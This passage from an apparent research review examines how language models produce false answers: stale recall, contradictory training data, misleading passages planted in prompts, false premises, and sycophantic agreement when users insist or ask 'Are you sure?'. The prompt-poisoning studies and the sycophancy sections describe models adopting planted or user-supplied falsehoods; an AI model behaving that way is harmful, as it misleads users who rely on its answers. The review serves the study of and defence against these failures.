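- Directions obtained by subtracting average activations did overlap with one another, with cosines for drift of up to 0.60, but the trained probes did not.

Several of these tests would give nearly the same result for related signals. Correctness and uncertainty are related, as the researchers note, and the directions found for them by subtracting averages have cosines between −0.37 and −0.92. But the trained probes for correctness and uncertainty had cosines of at most 0.15, and deleting the nuisance directions changed no probe's AUROC by more than 0.008, including those two. This is partly because the researchers removed the influence of correctness from the uncertainty measure before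 training the uncertainty probe. Since related signals can pass these tests, passing them is weak evidence that drift is independent.

The score correlations are more informative. They ranged from −0.13 to −0.40 between correctness and uncertainty, but only from −0.02 to −0.12 between correctness and drift. Deleting ten directions also affected the correctness–uncertainty pair somewhat more (by up to 0.020). These results make it unlikely that the drift probe simply detects errors. It could still be detecting relation and year, since a probe that did so could be just as independent of correctness.

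### Why error detectors seem blind to stale answers

Elbadry and colleagues also report that existing detectors fail on stale answers. Semantic entropy, simple confidence measures, and probes trained to predict correctness or uncertainty had average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.57 on the drift labels, compared with 0.89 for the drift probe. They take this to mean that such detectors are structurally unable to detect drift.

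But under these labels, a detector has to separate drifted questions from undrifted ones, and the models got most of the undrifted ones wrong too. Of Llama-2's 2,020 answers to undrifted questions, 1,741 (86%) were wrong. A perfect error detector would score every wrong answer 1 and every right answer 0. If all the drifted answers are wrong, each one scores higher than 14% of the undrifted answers and ties with the other 86%. Ties count half, so the detector's AUROC would be 0.14 + 0.43 = 0.57. The same calculation for the other five models gives AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.62.

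A detector that caught every stale answer and never raised a false alarm would therefore have scored almost as badly as the detectors in the study. (These counts cover all years, and the researchers don't break them down for the post-cutoff years used in the test.) The near-chance scores show, unsurprisingly, that error detectors don't detect drift, but not whether they flag stale answers as errors, which a user would want to know.

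In the study, the average entropy of the model's prediction was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale-recall answers and 2.93 for confabulations. At the threshold the researchers chose, entropy flagged 45% of the stale-recall answers. The model was more confident in about 31% of the stale-recall answers than in the median correct answer. That share would be 50% if it were as confident in stale-recall answers as in correct ones. Confidence therefore detects stale-recall answers poorly, though better than chance, and on average it also distinguishes them from confabulations. These figures don't cover answers like Wolf, where there is more reason to expect the model to be confident.

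### Whether the network produces them differently

Besides what a probe can read, Elbadry and colleagues examined how the network arrives at its answers. For each stale-recall answer and each confabulation, they measured how much each MLP layer added to the score of the token the model produced. The average curves across layers were very similar for the two kinds of answer, with correlations of 0.815 for Qwen, 0.883 for Llama-3.1 and 0.947 to 0.997 for the other four models. In each model, both curves peaked at the same layer.

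The researchers conclude that the retrieval circuit behaves identically in both failures, which, if true, would support the view that stale answers and confabulations come from one process. But they don't show the curve for correct answers. MLP layers near the top of a transformer may contribute most to whatever token comes next, true or false. All three curves would then look alike, and the similarity wouldn't be evidence about errors. Correlation also ignores size, so two curves can correlate perfectly even if the layers contribute twice as much in one case. The measurement also leaves out the attention heads, which matter both for choosing between years and for distinguishing associated from unassociated hallucinations.

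The steering experiments tested whether the models use the drift signal. Elbadry and colleagues took the average difference in activations between stale-recall and correct answers about heads of government, then removed that direction from the activations. In Llama-2, none of 300 answers changed. In Mistral, 5 of 58 stale-recall answers and 16 of 100 confabulations changed, and in Llama-3.1 the figures were 7 of 75 and 12 of 100. If this direction produced stale answers, removing it should have changed them far more often than confabulations, but in both Mistral and Llama-3.1 it changed a smaller share of them.

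Adding the direction had a larger effect. At a strength equal to the average length of the residual-stream vector, it lowered the stale answer's score in all five models tested, while the current holder's score rose or stayed about the same. But it also lowered the scores of confabulated answers, and of correct answers in three of the five models. The researchers conclude that the direction encodes competition between possible holders rather than staleness itself. That reading is sensible, but such a large addition might disturb any answer, and they don't report the effect of a random direction of the same size.

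Neither intervention comes close to showing a double dissociation between stale answers and confabulations. Researchers might look for one in the temporal heads, which affect dated facts but not unchanging ones. However, when Park and colleagues switched these heads off, they measured the probability of right answers and didn't check whether invented names became more or less common.

### Two kinds of outdated answer

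The study's labels group together two kinds of error, and the difference between them may matter more than the one the study set out to test. When Llama-2 names Wolf as governor in 2024, it gives the latest answer it could have learned, so its recall worked but the answer is out of date. When it names Tuchel as the coach in 2026, its training data probably covered his departure and his successors, but it produces the older name anyway. That looks like a failure to choose between stored answers, similar to the Arctic fox and Caerleon errors, where a model had the right answer but gave another.

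If this is correct, answers like Tuchel should depend on the mechanism for dates that Niwa and colleagues traced, and strengthening the influence of the year should change some of them to later holders of the position. Doing so couldn't change Wolf to Shapiro in a model that has never read that Shapiro won. Park and colleagues have done something similar for errors about past years. They recorded the output of a temporal head on prompts the model had answered correctly, then added it to a prompt where the model had wrongly named Vladimir Putin. The model then named Dmitry Medvedev, the right president for that year.

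To test whether ordinary stale answers differ from confabulations, researchers would need to compare three groups within one relation: obsolete-current answers, invented answers about equally famous subjects, and correct answers. If the stale answers were indistinguishable from the correct ones, that would suggest stale answers have no mechanism of their own. Llama-2's 165 obsolete-current answers might be enough for a first attempt, but the other five models gave only 19 to 81 each, before any matching.

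## Contradictory training data

When Llama-2 names Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain, its training data probably contained texts that name him and texts that name his successors. Those texts don't conflict once a reader accounts for their dates. Including a date in the question would not help a model resolve other contradictions, such as two websites giving different birth dates for the same painter.

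Researchers call the resulting inconsistency inside the model *intra-memory conflict*. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from two other kinds of conflict. In a *context-memory conflict*, the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, as when a pasted document puts the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town. In an *inter-context conflict*, two documents in the prompt contradict each other. An intra-memory conflict lies within what the model has learned, so it can occur without a misleading prompt. It typically shows up when the model gives different answers to a question and a paraphrase of it.

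Inconsistent answers are weak evidence that a model's training texts contradicted each other. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may name a different father each time someone rephrases the question, even if no texts disagreed about her. A model may also train on two incompatible claims and repeat only one of them. To study contradictory training data, researchers need to know what the texts said, which is easiest if they write the texts themselves.

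### What decides which claim the model repeats

How often a subject and a possible answer appear together in the training data can influence which answer a model gives. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted this in the Pile, the public text collection used to train GPT-J. GPT-J answered that Google owns Bell Labs. Bell Labs appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia, the correct answer, in 1,744. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did. The share was 95% for facts whose right answer ranked lowest by this count, partly because almost any plausible wrong answer then has a higher count.

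Most of these errors probably don't come from contradictory claims. Few documents that mention both Bell Labs and Google say that one owns the other, so "Google" looks more like an associated hallucination. Raw counts of how often a subject and answer appear together are also a crude measure. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) describes facts that models recall well even though the subject and answer rarely appear together, because the answer appears almost every time the subject does. Models recall other facts badly despite high counts, because the subject and answer each appear far more often without the other.

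Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested real contradictions. They invented 1,000 people and trained LLaMA-2-7B on ten short biographies of each. Five gave one version of the person's birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer, and the other five gave a different version in another style. They then counted how often the model gave the first version a higher probability than the second. Because each version appeared equally often, a model that ignored style would favor the first about 50% of the time.

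The model preferred the newspaper version to the version written like a novel 64% of the time, and to the social-media version 61% of the time. It preferred correctly spelled texts to misspelled ones 60% of the time. It showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. When the test sentences were written like a novel, the model still preferred the newspaper version to the novel version 65% of the time, so it wasn't just matching the style of the test sentences.

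Li and colleagues suspected that models learn which kinds of text usually agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they made up two sets of newspaper names and had a newspaper from each set give conflicting facts about each person described in the training data. For some people, neutral texts also supported one version or the other. For the rest, the model had only the two conflicting reports. When the neutral texts supported both sets equally, the model had almost no preference between the reports about the remaining people. The more the neutral texts supported one set, the more the model preferred that set's reports about the remaining people too. The same procedure removed the preference for newspapers over novels when support was equal, and reversed it when nine texts in ten supported the novels.

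*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports a related effect, found by some of the researchers who later looked for traces of training order. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions saying which alias belonged to whom. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions that began with the first string always agreed with the question-and-answer pairs in the training data, and those that began with the second never did. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions alone, and it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions began with the reliable string.

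The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions. When a more direct test asked for the name behind an alias, a string the model had never seen before worked better than the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain why. The new definitions also didn't contradict each other, so this experiment shows that a source's record affects how much a model learns from it. The experiment with invented newspapers shows that a source's record can also affect which of several conflicting claims a model adopts. Both experiments trained existing models briefly on artificial text, and the effects may differ in ordinary training.

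Any of these influences can favor a false claim. A legend such as the one about the Great Wall may be repeated more often, while its corrections appear in more formal texts. If the balance between these influences differed between two models, one could repeat the legend and the other the correction, even if both retrieved their answers in the same way.

### Two biographies for one person

*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) examines the internals of models trained on contradictory biographies. The biographies describe 2,000 invented people, half of whom have a second biography that gives a different university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli studied at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and at the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The names are gibberish so that they could not have appeared in earlier training data, and each begins with a different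 token, which makes the two answers easy to trace through the network.

The researchers trained four models on these texts: GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B. They also trained a clean version of each on the same data without the second biographies. Given a prompt that ended just before the disputed name, the models trained on both biographies produced the second biography's answer for 486 to 503 of the 1,000 people. That is about half, as one would expect when each claim appears in one text.

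Next, Pham and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer and measured the entropy of the prediction. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell similarly in the conflicted model and its twin until about layer 40. After that, it kept falling toward 0 in the twin but rose toward 1 in the conflicted model. (An even split between two universities would give an entropy of 1 if they measured it in bits.) The other three models showed a similar pattern.

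The researchers conclude that the model commits to a prediction early and that conflicting knowledge comes into play only in its final layers. The curves also fit a simpler explanation. The model can't show a conflict between two universities until it has retrieved at least one of them. If the name of any university becomes readable only in the late layers, conflict will first be visible there too, wherever the model stores the two claims. The logit lens is also less reliable in earlier layers, as the researchers acknowledge.

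The researchers also used the clean twins as a source of activations for patching. In ordinary patching, they would have had to take activations from a prompt about someone else who attended the University of Ukopnwm, and that person would differ from Cavalli in other ways. With a twin, they could run the same prompt about Cavalli through both models and copy activations at the last token from the twin into the conflicted model. They patched cases where the conflicted model gave the second biography's answer and counted how often this changed the answer to the first biography's.

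They repeated this with facts about real subjects from DynamicQA, a question set described below. The table shows the share of answers that changed when they patched the best single attention layer, the 30 attention heads that contributed most in each case, or a fixed set of heads that mattered in many cases.

| Model | One layer: invented / real | 30 heads: invented / real | Fixed set: invented / real |
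|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.214 / 0.141 | 0.681 / 0.478 | 0.047 / 0.028 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.619 / 0.425 | 0.805 / 0.526 | 0.469 / 0.293 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.665 / 0.303 | 0.978 / 0.611 | 0.331 / 0.161 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.586 / 0.274 | 0.921 / 0.354 | 0.515 / 0.142 |

Patching worked less well on real subjects in every model. Pham and colleagues attribute this partly to overlap between the heads that contribute to each answer. After they removed heads that contributed strongly to both answers, OPT had an average of 14 heads left per case for invented people and 7 for real subjects. The other models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. The real names had appeared many times in the models' earlier training, so the heads may be less specialized for one claim.

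The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers checked only the first token of the answer for invented people but compared whole names for real subjects, which is probably a stricter test. The "real" conflicts are also partly artificial, because the researchers made them by swapping a substitute answer into a passage about a real subject and training the models on both versions. The clean twin wasn't trained on the altered passages, but it kept what it had learned about the subject in its original training, including any contradictions.

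The last column gives the results of a test for a single circuit that handles every conflict. The test patched a fixed set of heads that were among the 30 most important in at least half of the 1,000 cases. This changed far fewer answers than patching heads chosen case by case. Pham and colleagues infer that there is probably no universal conflict circuit, and that separate circuits instead retrieve the two claims, with the model giving whichever claim the prompt activates more strongly. Consistent with this, boosting the heads that supported the first answer changed 84% to 99% of answers about invented people and 48% to 78% of those about real subjects. The boosting method comes from *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025).

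The inference about a universal circuit is tentative, as the researchers say. GPT-2 XL's fixed set had only 5 heads out of 1,200, too few for a fair test. The 24 heads in Qwen3's set changed about half of the answers about invented people, but they might simply retrieve anybody's university or employer, in which case they wouldn't be a conflict circuit. The experiments also leave out the MLP layers, which matter for factual recall in most models.

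If the account is right, falsehoods learned from contradictory training data have no mechanism of their own. Neither of Cavalli's two universities exists, so only the labelling makes one of them the true answer. A model that answers "Ohfgrgr" does the same kind of thing as one that answers "Ukopnwm". A model should also do the same kind of thing when it repeats the Great Wall legend as when it gives the correction, even though the legend is false.

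### Whether conflict leaves a signature

A conflict could still leave a detectable trace, most obviously uncertainty, whichever answer the model gives. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, reasoned that competing claims in the training data should spread a model's probability over several answers. They collected 2,500 static facts, 2,495 temporal facts, which change over time, and 694 disputable facts, which depend on one's viewpoint. They couldn't search the models' training data, so they used edit histories as a proxy. A fact counted as temporal if its Wikidata entry had been edited more than once, and as disputable if editors of a controversial Wikipedia article had repeatedly reversed each other's wording.

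They then measured semantic entropy. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, later repeated the measurement with the same models and code. Each cell gives the original value and then the repeated one. (The formula differs from the one given earlier, so the scale does too.)

| Model | Static | Temporal | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.7 / 15.2 | 17.4 / 17.3 | 19.0 / 17.9 |
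| Mistral-7B | 11.5 / 11.2 | 11.7 / 11.3 | 12.4 / 12.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 10.4 / 10.4 | 11.1 / 11.0 | 10.4 / 10.3 |

Disputable facts had the highest entropy in two of the three models, but not in Qwen2. Dey and colleagues see no general trend toward higher entropy for temporal and disputable facts. Their figures support the hypothesis slightly more than this suggests, since temporal facts had higher entropy than static ones in all three models. But Llama-2's entropy for static facts fell by 2.5 between the two studies, more than the gap between static and temporal facts in either study.

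Gaps in what the models learned may be hiding the effect. After Dey and colleagues corrected an error in the original scoring code, the models' accuracy on the static questions was only 17% to 23%. A model that hasn't learned who wrote a screenplay will produce many different names, so its entropy will be high even if no two texts disagreed. The labels separating static from temporal facts are also unreliable. A film's director doesn't change, but a question about the director could be labeled temporal if somebody had corrected the entry. Of the 2,495 temporal facts, 1,369 had an edit count of just two.

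Marjanović and colleagues also reported that conflicted facts are harder to correct through the prompt. When they supplied a passage with a different answer, Llama-2 adopted it for 78% of static questions but only 61% of temporal and 64% of disputable ones. Dey and colleagues also found that Llama-2 adopted the new answer most often for static questions in this set. But on MuLan, Fierro and colleagues' collection of changeable and fixed relations, they found that Llama-2 adopted it more often for changeable facts (80%) than for fixed ones with a single answer (70%). Resistance to correction therefore depends too much on the choice of questions to serve as a sign of conflict.

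A probe might detect conflict where entropy doesn't, but the only direct attempt here to detect real conflicts from activations failed. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognize questions on which a model had learned about both an old and a new office-holder but favoured the old one. On subjects held out of training, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66 in four models, little better than guessing. Such questions were rare, with only 32 to 87 in each test set, and a probe with more examples might do better.

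The only clear trace of conflict so far is the late rise in entropy in models trained on invented biographies, and that could be ordinary uncertainty. Pham and colleagues compared people who had two biographies with people who had one, but didn't include people who had none, about whom a model would also be uncertain. If the model split its probability between two universities for someone with no biography, the entropy could be the same.

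Two additions to their design would help. The first is to include people who are absent from the training data, chosen so that the model's answers about them have the same entropy as its answers about people with conflicting texts. Blocking attention to the name should remove both candidate answers if the model learned them from conflicting texts, but should change little if it is guessing. The second is to vary how many texts support each claim. If nine texts name one university and one names another, a model that reproduces those proportions has an entropy of 0.33 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split. A probe for conflict should still detect it in the nine-to-one case. If the probe's score fell with the entropy, it would be detecting only uncertainty.

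### Old and new office-holders

Hossain and colleagues built their study around cases that are stale and conflicted at once. They collected 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 in five kinds of post, such as head of state, chief executive and head coach. A case counts as a *parametric temporal conflict* if the model favours the old holder when asked the plain question $q$, but strongly favours the new one when the question includes a date $c$:

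$$P(\text{old}\mid q) > P(\text{new}\mid q) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{new}\mid q,c) \gg P(\text{old}\mid q,c)$$

The test included only records where the model gave the new holder's name a reasonable probability when given the date (an average of at least about 5% per token). Between 4% and 10% of these were conflicts, depending on the model. So a model can learn about the new office-holder and still favour the old one, but this was uncommon in the test. The test also compared only two names. When the models could write anything, they often produced no name at all.

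Adding "In 2022:" or a similar phrase to the question shifted 61% to 81% of the conflicts to the new holder, but this result follows from the study's definition, because the researchers had selected cases that a date shifts. They also copied the last token's vector from the dated question into the plain one, which changed 72% to 85% of the preferences at the best layer. The best layers were near the top of each network, where that vector already largely determines the output, so this doesn't show where the network determines the name.

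Their steering result is more informative. Adding the average difference between dated and plain questions changed 29% to 62% of the preferences, depending on the model, compared with 18% to 31% for a random direction of the same size. The gap was wide in the larger of two Qwen models, at 62% against 18%, but narrow in Mistral, at 29% against 24%. At least in some models, information about the date helps decide between two stored names, which fits the temporal heads and the two routes for the year described in the last section.

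Ordinary stale answers, such as "Tom Wolf", don't require conflicting claims in the training data, because the change came after the data ended. Staleness and conflict therefore overlap only when the change happened before the cutoff, as with Tuchel. In those cases, an outdated claim differs from a disputed one because a date can reconcile the outdated claim with its replacement. This difference should be testable inside a model.

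Researchers could invent three groups of companies and train a model on ten texts about each company, in shuffled order. In the first group, five texts would say that Adams ran the company until 2019, and five would say that Baker has run it since. In the second, five texts from one newspaper would name Adams, and five from another would name Baker for the same years. In the third, all ten texts would name Adams. The researchers would then ask the model who runs each company now and examine the cases where it answers "Adams", matching the first two groups on the model's confidence.

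Weakening the model's information about the year should change how often it says "Adams" in the first group but not the second. Training the model on other stories that Adams's newspaper got wrong, which makes the paper less credible, should change the second group but not the first, if the two newspapers are equally mixed across the first group. Together, these results would be a double dissociation between outdated and contradictory claims, but both kinds could still share a last step in which the two names compete and the stronger one becomes the answer. If boosting the heads that support Baker changed both groups equally, that would be evidence for a shared last step.

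The third group would show what an answer looks like without any competition, as with ordinary stale answers.

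## Falsehood induced through the prompt

When a planted document says "Cape Town" but the model learned "Paris" in training, the false claim is in the prompt and the true one is in the weights. Researchers can delete the false claim and check whether the model then answers correctly. They can't do this when the weights hold both claims.

A prompt may contain a false claim because a question assumes it, a document states it, or the user keeps insisting on it. Reading a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so none of these can erase a fact the model has learned. But the model may fail to retrieve the fact while the false claim is in the prompt, or retrieve it and copy the false answer anyway. It may also detect that the claim is false and still answer as if it were true.

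### Misleading documents

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J false sentences only about countries whose capitals the models knew, such as one naming Rome as the capital of France, and then asked for the capital. They found that some attention heads in the middle and later layers (*memory heads*) bring the remembered answer, Paris, to the last token, while others (*context heads*) copy the answer in the prompt, Rome. When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking attention from the last token to the false answer made the remembered answer more probable. On this account, the model retrieves both answers and they compete at the last token.

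Switching off the heads that worked against memory raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models. Switching off the heads that worked against the prompt raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. The apparent double dissociation may just be two interventions shifting the same balance in opposite directions, because every answer initially came from either memory or the prompt. The first result does show that the models could still retrieve the right answer in most cases.

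The two kinds of head are less distinct than they first seemed. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li and colleagues compared a single false sentence with a coherent passage that argued for the same false answer. Of the four heads in a small Gemma model that most affected the planted answer when the prompt contained only the sentence, two had the opposite effect with the passage. Switching off one of those two moved the planted answer's probability by 0.13 in one direction with the sentence and by 0.17 in the other with the passage.

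Interventions that helped individually could also work against each other. With the passage in the prompt, the right answer had a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the best component raised this to 0.12, and intervening on the best three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the best ten raised it to only 0.14. A head's effect depends on its input from earlier layers, so "memory head" and "context head" describe a head's role in a particular prompt. Li and colleagues got better results by recording the outputs of a few consistently helpful heads in one run and adding scaled copies of those outputs in a second run. The models then answered mostly from memory even with the persuasive passage, so the fact was still retrievable.

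A model may also have no accessible fact that contradicts a misleading prompt. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters 532 questions, each with five passages. One passage supported a wrong answer, and the other four contained no answer. Across several sets of instructions, the models gave 2,350 answers and otherwise declined. Of those answers, 59.6% repeated the wrong answer from the passage, 36.2% were other errors, and only 4.3% were right. Without any passages, the models answered just 12.0% of the questions correctly. This figure may understate what they had learned, because they could decline, but in many cases they probably had no accessible fact for the passage to override.

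One attack can therefore produce two errors that look different to a user. In one example, the question is who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", and the altered passage names Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. A model that answers "Anne Archer" has repeated an adversarially induced falsehood. If it names a third singer, the answer looks like a confabulation, although the false passage may have caused it.

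There is some evidence that the altered passage often led the models to answer when they would otherwise have declined, even if they didn't give the planted answer. When Setiawan told the models to decline if the passages were insufficient, they answered at most 1% of the questions whose passages contained no answer. With the altered passage present, they answered 41.6% on average. This resembles the case where Claude invented a paper by Andrej Karpathy because his name was familiar, but nobody has checked whether similar features are involved. Some of the answers counted as other errors may also be names from the remaining passages, or correct answers in wording that the scoring missed.

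### False premises

A falsehood is harder to catch when a question presupposes it, because the question is about something else. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) gives the example of a question about the population of London that calls it the capital of France. The paper tests Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English, on 25 facts with five versions of a falsehood about each. The model accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts when the prompt presupposed it, but for only one to four, depending on the version, when the prompt stated it openly and asked for the truth.

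The prompts in this comparison differ both in how they express the falsehood and in what they ask. The paper describes the question as identical in every version, but its London example doesn't ask for the capital of France. A model that replies with a population has answered the question without objecting to its premise, which is a different failure from naming the wrong capital.

Davide and Collovà then looked for the right answer inside the model. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which is similar to the logit lens but accounts for how later layers transform a vector. In 25 of the 29 errors, the right answer ranked among the top ten tokens somewhere in layers 19 to 29, but it ranked first in only five. So the true answer usually stays readable inside the model even when the output agrees with the false one. This is weak evidence that the model detects the falsehood, because the words "capital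 of France" should make "Paris" more prominent in any model that has learned the association. For a question about the Mona Lisa, the lens also showed the names of competing painters.

Removing the direction for the false name restored the right answer in 11 of the 25 cases and made the response worse in three, while removing a random direction restored none. In a check on prompts the model answered correctly, removing the direction for the right name eliminated that name from the response in 99 of 116 cases. The procedure therefore works much like banning a word, and the 11 restored answers suggest that the right name was often the model's next most likely answer.

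Davide and Collovà also trained a probe that recognized false premises with 77% accuracy. Removing its direction didn't restore any correct answers, and they conclude that the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. But the probe worked best at layer 10, and they removed its direction only from layers 19 to 29, so the model may have used the information before layer 19. The study is also small, and 18 of the 25 cases come from the presupposed version.

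Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case in *Knowing but Not Correcting* that models fail to correct errors they could correct. They wrote 300 requests with false premises and presented each one both alone and inside an ordinary task. When asked about the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that the car launched in 2012. When the same question was part of a request for a literature review, with instructions about format and scope, the model described the 2008 debut as fact.

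Alone, the eight models in the study corrected 80% to 99% of the false premises. Inside a task, they accepted between 19% and 90% of the premises they had previously corrected. These rates need some care, because a premise counted as accepted if the model went along with it in any of up to ten differently worded requests. A model that slips one time in five would do so at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time. A separate test used a single combination of task instructions and gave much lower rates for most models:

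| Model | Accepted in any of up to ten requests (share of premises corrected alone) | Accepted with one combination (share of all 300) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.0% | 4.0% |

To find where the correction gets lost, the study examined 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B, a 32-layer model, corrected when they were presented alone but accepted inside a task. The vectors at the false claim's tokens were nearly identical in both conditions (cosine above 0.99), and a measure of how improbable the claim's wording was under the model also agreed closely (correlation of 0.96). At the last token, the vectors for the two conditions overlapped in layers 3 to 7 and were furthest apart in layers 11 to 23. Inside a task, the last token's attention to the false claim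 was about 0.6 times as strong in layers 3 to 11 as when the claim was presented alone, but 2 to 2.3 times as strong in layers 19 to 27.

The researchers conclude that the model detects the error in the claim, but that the task draws attention away from it while the middle layers settle on a response. By the time attention returns to the claim, the model has already selected a response that accepts it. The failure would then be in how the model selects a response rather than in its knowledge.

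That may be right, but the measurements support it less than they seem to. A token's vector can depend only on the text before it. In the published examples, the instructions about format and scope come after the false claim, so they can't affect the vectors there. The claim is also worded the same way in both conditions, so it should be about equally improbable in each. To show that the model registers an error, the researchers would have to compare false claims with true ones, for example by changing 2008 to 2012. The results for attention and the last token compare a bare question with a longer request, so they could reflect differences in length and format. It would be better to compare full requests where the model corrected the premise with those where it didn't.

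The steering experiment is better evidence. The researchers took the average difference in activations between the two conditions at the last token and added it at layer 11 while the model answered the full requests. The correction rate rose from 0% to 58.2%. In a comparison with a random direction, the rate was 50% with the steering direction and 10% with the random one. The steering supplied no facts about cars or dates, so the model must already have had them. However, steering also lowered accuracy on a general reasoning test from 78% to 61%, and it may work by weakening the effect of task instructions in general.

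*Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024), an older account, places the failure earlier in the model's processing. It describes attention heads that attend mainly to the words around a false detail and not to its connection with the subject. If this is right, the model never makes the comparison that would expose the error. The steering result doesn't rule this out, because the added direction might make the model check the premise rather than output a correction it had already computed.

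### Insistence by the user

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used multiple-choice science questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly until the user stated a wrong answer. One layer at a time, they replaced the last token's vector with the one from the same question without the user's opinion. This began to restore the right answer from about layer 12. In a control that swapped the letters of two options and stated no opinion, the same kind of replacement had an effect only from layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token before this retrieval.

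A small set of early attention heads carries the user's opinion. Switching them off removed most of the agreement with the user but barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. Later heads normally pass on the right answer, but they pass on the user's answer when the opinion is present. Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same for multiple-choice and open-ended questions, so the heads don't just copy option letters. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads.

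Pressure from the user can also induce a false answer when the prompt contains none to copy. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of attention heads suppressed the original correct answer and promoted another.

Models also adopt claims from sources other than the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, attributed the same wrong answers to users, experts, reference works and lookup tools. Four leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed claims from all of these sources, and followed apparently credible ones more often than the user. Telling the models that the user wouldn't see the answer made little difference. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also adopted suggestions from a credible source much less often (27% against 98%). Half of these suggestions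 were correct, so Opus 5 was wrong to reject some of them.

Shapira and colleagues found a tiny set of weights in open models that support agreement with the user. Setting these weights to zero reduced agreement and left most other abilities intact, but also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Repeating a user's error and accepting a valid correction therefore depend partly on the same weights.

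Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested whether a model retains a fact after longer arguments against it. They picked questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, then argued for a false answer until the model adopted it. In 46 such cases with Llama 3.2 3B, they asked the original question again and told the model to disregard earlier claims. It answered correctly 16 times with the whole conversation still in the prompt, and 42 times when they replaced the conversation with the question and a neutral reply. The fact remained available, but the conversation made it harder to retrieve or state. Similar differences in Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically reliable.

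Models that fail to return to the right answer sometimes decline or hedge instead of repeating the false one. In an earlier run with five models, Dutta and colleagues collected 126 responses with the whole conversation in place. Of these, 68 were right, 20 repeated the false answer, and 36 declined or hedged.

A conversation can also change the internal signal that researchers might use to check whether a model retains a fact. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction in a Gemma model that separates factual from non-factual answers. The model read prewritten conversations about consciousness and chakras that involved role-play or attempts to get around its training. The direction stayed fairly stable for general questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's subject. A probe along this direction could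 therefore indicate that the model had lost a fact, even if it would still state that fact in a new conversation.

Other internal readings can predict a model's answer without showing whether the model still has a separate record of the truth. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), activations during a model's written reasoning explained up to 74% of the variation in how strongly it favoured the right answer over the user's. Those activations help produce the model's probabilities, so they should predict them whether or not such a record exists.

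### A mechanism of its own

Of the four kinds of false answer, the case for a separate mechanism is strongest for those planted in the prompt. A model can produce invented, outdated and disputed answers by ordinary recall from its weights. A planted answer has to be carried from a particular place in the prompt to the last token, and researchers can block that route. Switching off the heads that carry the user's opinion comes close to meeting the criterion set out earlier, because it greatly reduces one kind of error and barely changes accuracy on plain questions, so it can't have changed the total number of ordinary errors much either. Nobody has shown the reverse, an intervention that reduces invented or outdated answers while the model copies false claims as often as before.

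The claim is much weaker if the comparison is with true answers. When Jin and colleagues put both a true and a false sentence about a capital in the prompt, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, and it appeared to copy that answer from the prompt instead of retrieving it from the weights. True and false answers can both be copied from the prompt by the same route, so disabling it would also stop a model from using an accurate document. A falsehood planted in the training data can't be copied this way if the question doesn't mention it.

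Some prompt-induced errors don't involve copying. A model can name a third singer, or drop a right answer when the user asks "Are you sure?", without the prompt containing the wrong answer it gives. Prompt-induced falsehood therefore has one well-supported mechanism when the prompt supplies the wrong answer, and at least one other when the prompt pressures the model without suggesting an answer.

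### Honest mistakes

A writer's motive doesn't change the model's computation, so an honest user's error can affect the model differently from an adversary's false claim only if their prompts differ. Adversaries can choose wording that works, so their claims may be more persuasive on average, but ordinary wording also works, as in the literature-review request, which contains nothing hostile. When Chen and colleagues tested increasingly forceful instructions on four models, all four accepted fewer premises under the openly adversarial version than under the next strongest one.

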